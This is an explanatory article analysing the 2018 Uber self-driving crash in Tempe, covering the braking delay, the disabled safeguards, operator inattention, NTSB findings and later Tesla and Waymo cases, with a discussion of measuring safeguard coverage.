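Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no alert at the start of it.

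After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The system would rarely use the braking option for a real hazard. The delay began only when the car could no longer avoid the collision within the limits, and at 70 km/h the car travelled another 19 metres during the delay. Braking within the limits could then help only if the obstacle had moved or the first estimate had been wrong. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, having slowed a little only because its route included a right turn ahead.

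Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a test driver who could not work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking. But the delay suppressed true alarms for as long as false ones.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and respected both limits, it would still have hit the woman at about 50 to 55 km/h. The jerk limit was the main obstacle, because deceleration would barely have reached 7 m/s² before impact. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 to 40 km/h.

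The earlier errors in path prediction mattered more. The car needed about 42 metres to stop within both limits, so the software had to recognise the danger about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. A correct prediction then would have left enough room to stop without emergency braking.

### The safeguards and the reasons for limiting them

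Uber's test programme had four safeguards that might have prevented the collision.

| Safeguard | State on the night | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and emergency brake | Inactive while Uber's system was driving | The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module could not rank commands from two systems. |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Waited one second and did not brake hard if a collision was unavoidable | False alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. |
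| Operator in the driver's seat | Looking down for most of the last 6 seconds | None. Company rules prohibited phone use. |
| Second operator in the passenger seat | Absent since a change of policy in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made it easier to record events, and using one operator per car allowed Uber to run more cars. |

Uber's own braking program relied on the same predicted path as the rest of the system, so it was not an independent check and could not detect the danger until the prediction was right. Volvo's brake did not depend on that prediction.

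### What Volvo's brake would probably have done

Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, varying her walking speed and crossing angle based on video from the car. In the simulation, Volvo's system detected that she was on a collision course when she was 50 metres away. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact.

Assuming the driver did nothing, the car avoided the woman in 17 of the 20 versions, because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

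Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The first assumption is optimistic, since Uber's system failed to recognise a person with a bicycle at night. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph (69 km/h), the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function could avoid or mitigate a collision.

Physical tests partly support the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 60 km/h, 10 km/h below the speed in Tempe.

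The warning might have helped even without automatic emergency braking. Police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 21 metres. A warning at 50 metres would have left the operator about 1.4 seconds to look up and start braking hard. The operator actually looked up only about one second before impact.

### The operator as monitor and fallback

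The operator was supposed to notice any error by the automated system and take over, so one person served as both monitor and fallback. Company rules required operators to watch the road, with their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. But this operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road.

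The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react. It also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in automated systems that rarely fail. A human monitor may therefore lose coverage as the automation improves. The lidar brake in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation also lost coverage after the driver improved, but inattention was not the cause.

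### Technical failure and company practice

The technical lessons do not depend on how Uber managed its staff. Any perception system can reclassify an object, and if it discards the object's past movement when it does, a wrong label can make it predict the wrong path. A fallback that is triggered only 0.2 seconds before impact has no time to act, however well the company trains its operators.

Company practice explains why there were so few safeguards against these errors. Uber's group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Their training included dummies crossing the road, but Uber's software could not anticipate jaywalking.

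Uber also had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

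The delay before braking was both a technical and an organisational issue. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms. But Uber combined the delay with a policy of not braking for unavoidable collisions, and it ran the car with Volvo's emergency brake switched off and a single operator. Uber should have assessed the risk of these decisions together, for the whole car, even if each had a plausible reason.

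### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped all road tests the next day and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). By then it had resolved the technical conflict that had kept Volvo's brake off. It had changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's warning and brake could remain active, and the two companies had set rules for which system takes priority when both command the brakes.

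After the collision, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to predict that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the braking delay in steps and then removed it. The system could also brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision it could not prevent. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

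Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. This does not show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph, because the new tests were slower and the perception software had also changed.

Uber also ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. The company told NTSB investigators that this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Braking gently from that point, at about 2.5 m/s², would have been enough to stop. But the developers already knew about this crash when they changed the software, so the result does not show how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation. Another developer has since acquired Uber's group, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

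### Two later cases

An open investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, also concerns late alarms. A runtime monitor on its cameras is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In July 2026, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such changes could slow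 the driver's response even when the monitor is right.

Waymo's driverless cars have no operator on board to correct such errors. In April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the cars failed to recognise the construction zones, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new version slows the car even when it detects only a possible construction zone. The recall report lists no collisions and does not give the number of events that began with a perception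 error.

### Why these cases give no coverage figure

A crash report describes only a failure that the safeguards missed, but calculating their coverage also requires the number of failures they caught. The Tempe crash is consistent with 99.9% coverage if Uber's safeguards had caught 999 earlier failures, and with zero coverage if they had caught none.

Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but one fatal crash in that many trips gives only a rough estimate of the fatal crash rate. If the trips are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 9,000 trips to 1 in 2 million. The estimate also covers the whole system, including its operators, so it cannot be used to determine how much any one safeguard contributed.

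Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Unnecessary braking may have contributed to some of these collisions, but the totals do not show how many. Operators could mark a takeover as "critical" on the tablet. Engineers could use these entries to start measuring the operators' coverage, but they would have to replay each event to determine whether the car would have crashed without the takeover.

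Volvo's 20 simulations were all variations of the same encounter. Volvo chose them to represent uncertainty about the pedestrian's movements rather than the range of dangers a car meets, so the result of 17 out of 20 doesn't mean 85% coverage.

Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). These totals are similarly limited because, without the distance driven, they do not show whether the cars became more or less safe. The Waymo was stationary in 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, so many of the crashes had little to do with missed obstacles.

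In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage and for the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where it correctly gave no alarm. Investigators could use the correct alarms and missed cases to calculate the share of poor-visibility cases in Tesla's data that the monitor detected. To calculate how many dangerous driving errors it catches in time, they would also need to know which of those cases led to such errors and whether each alarm left the driver enough time to respond.
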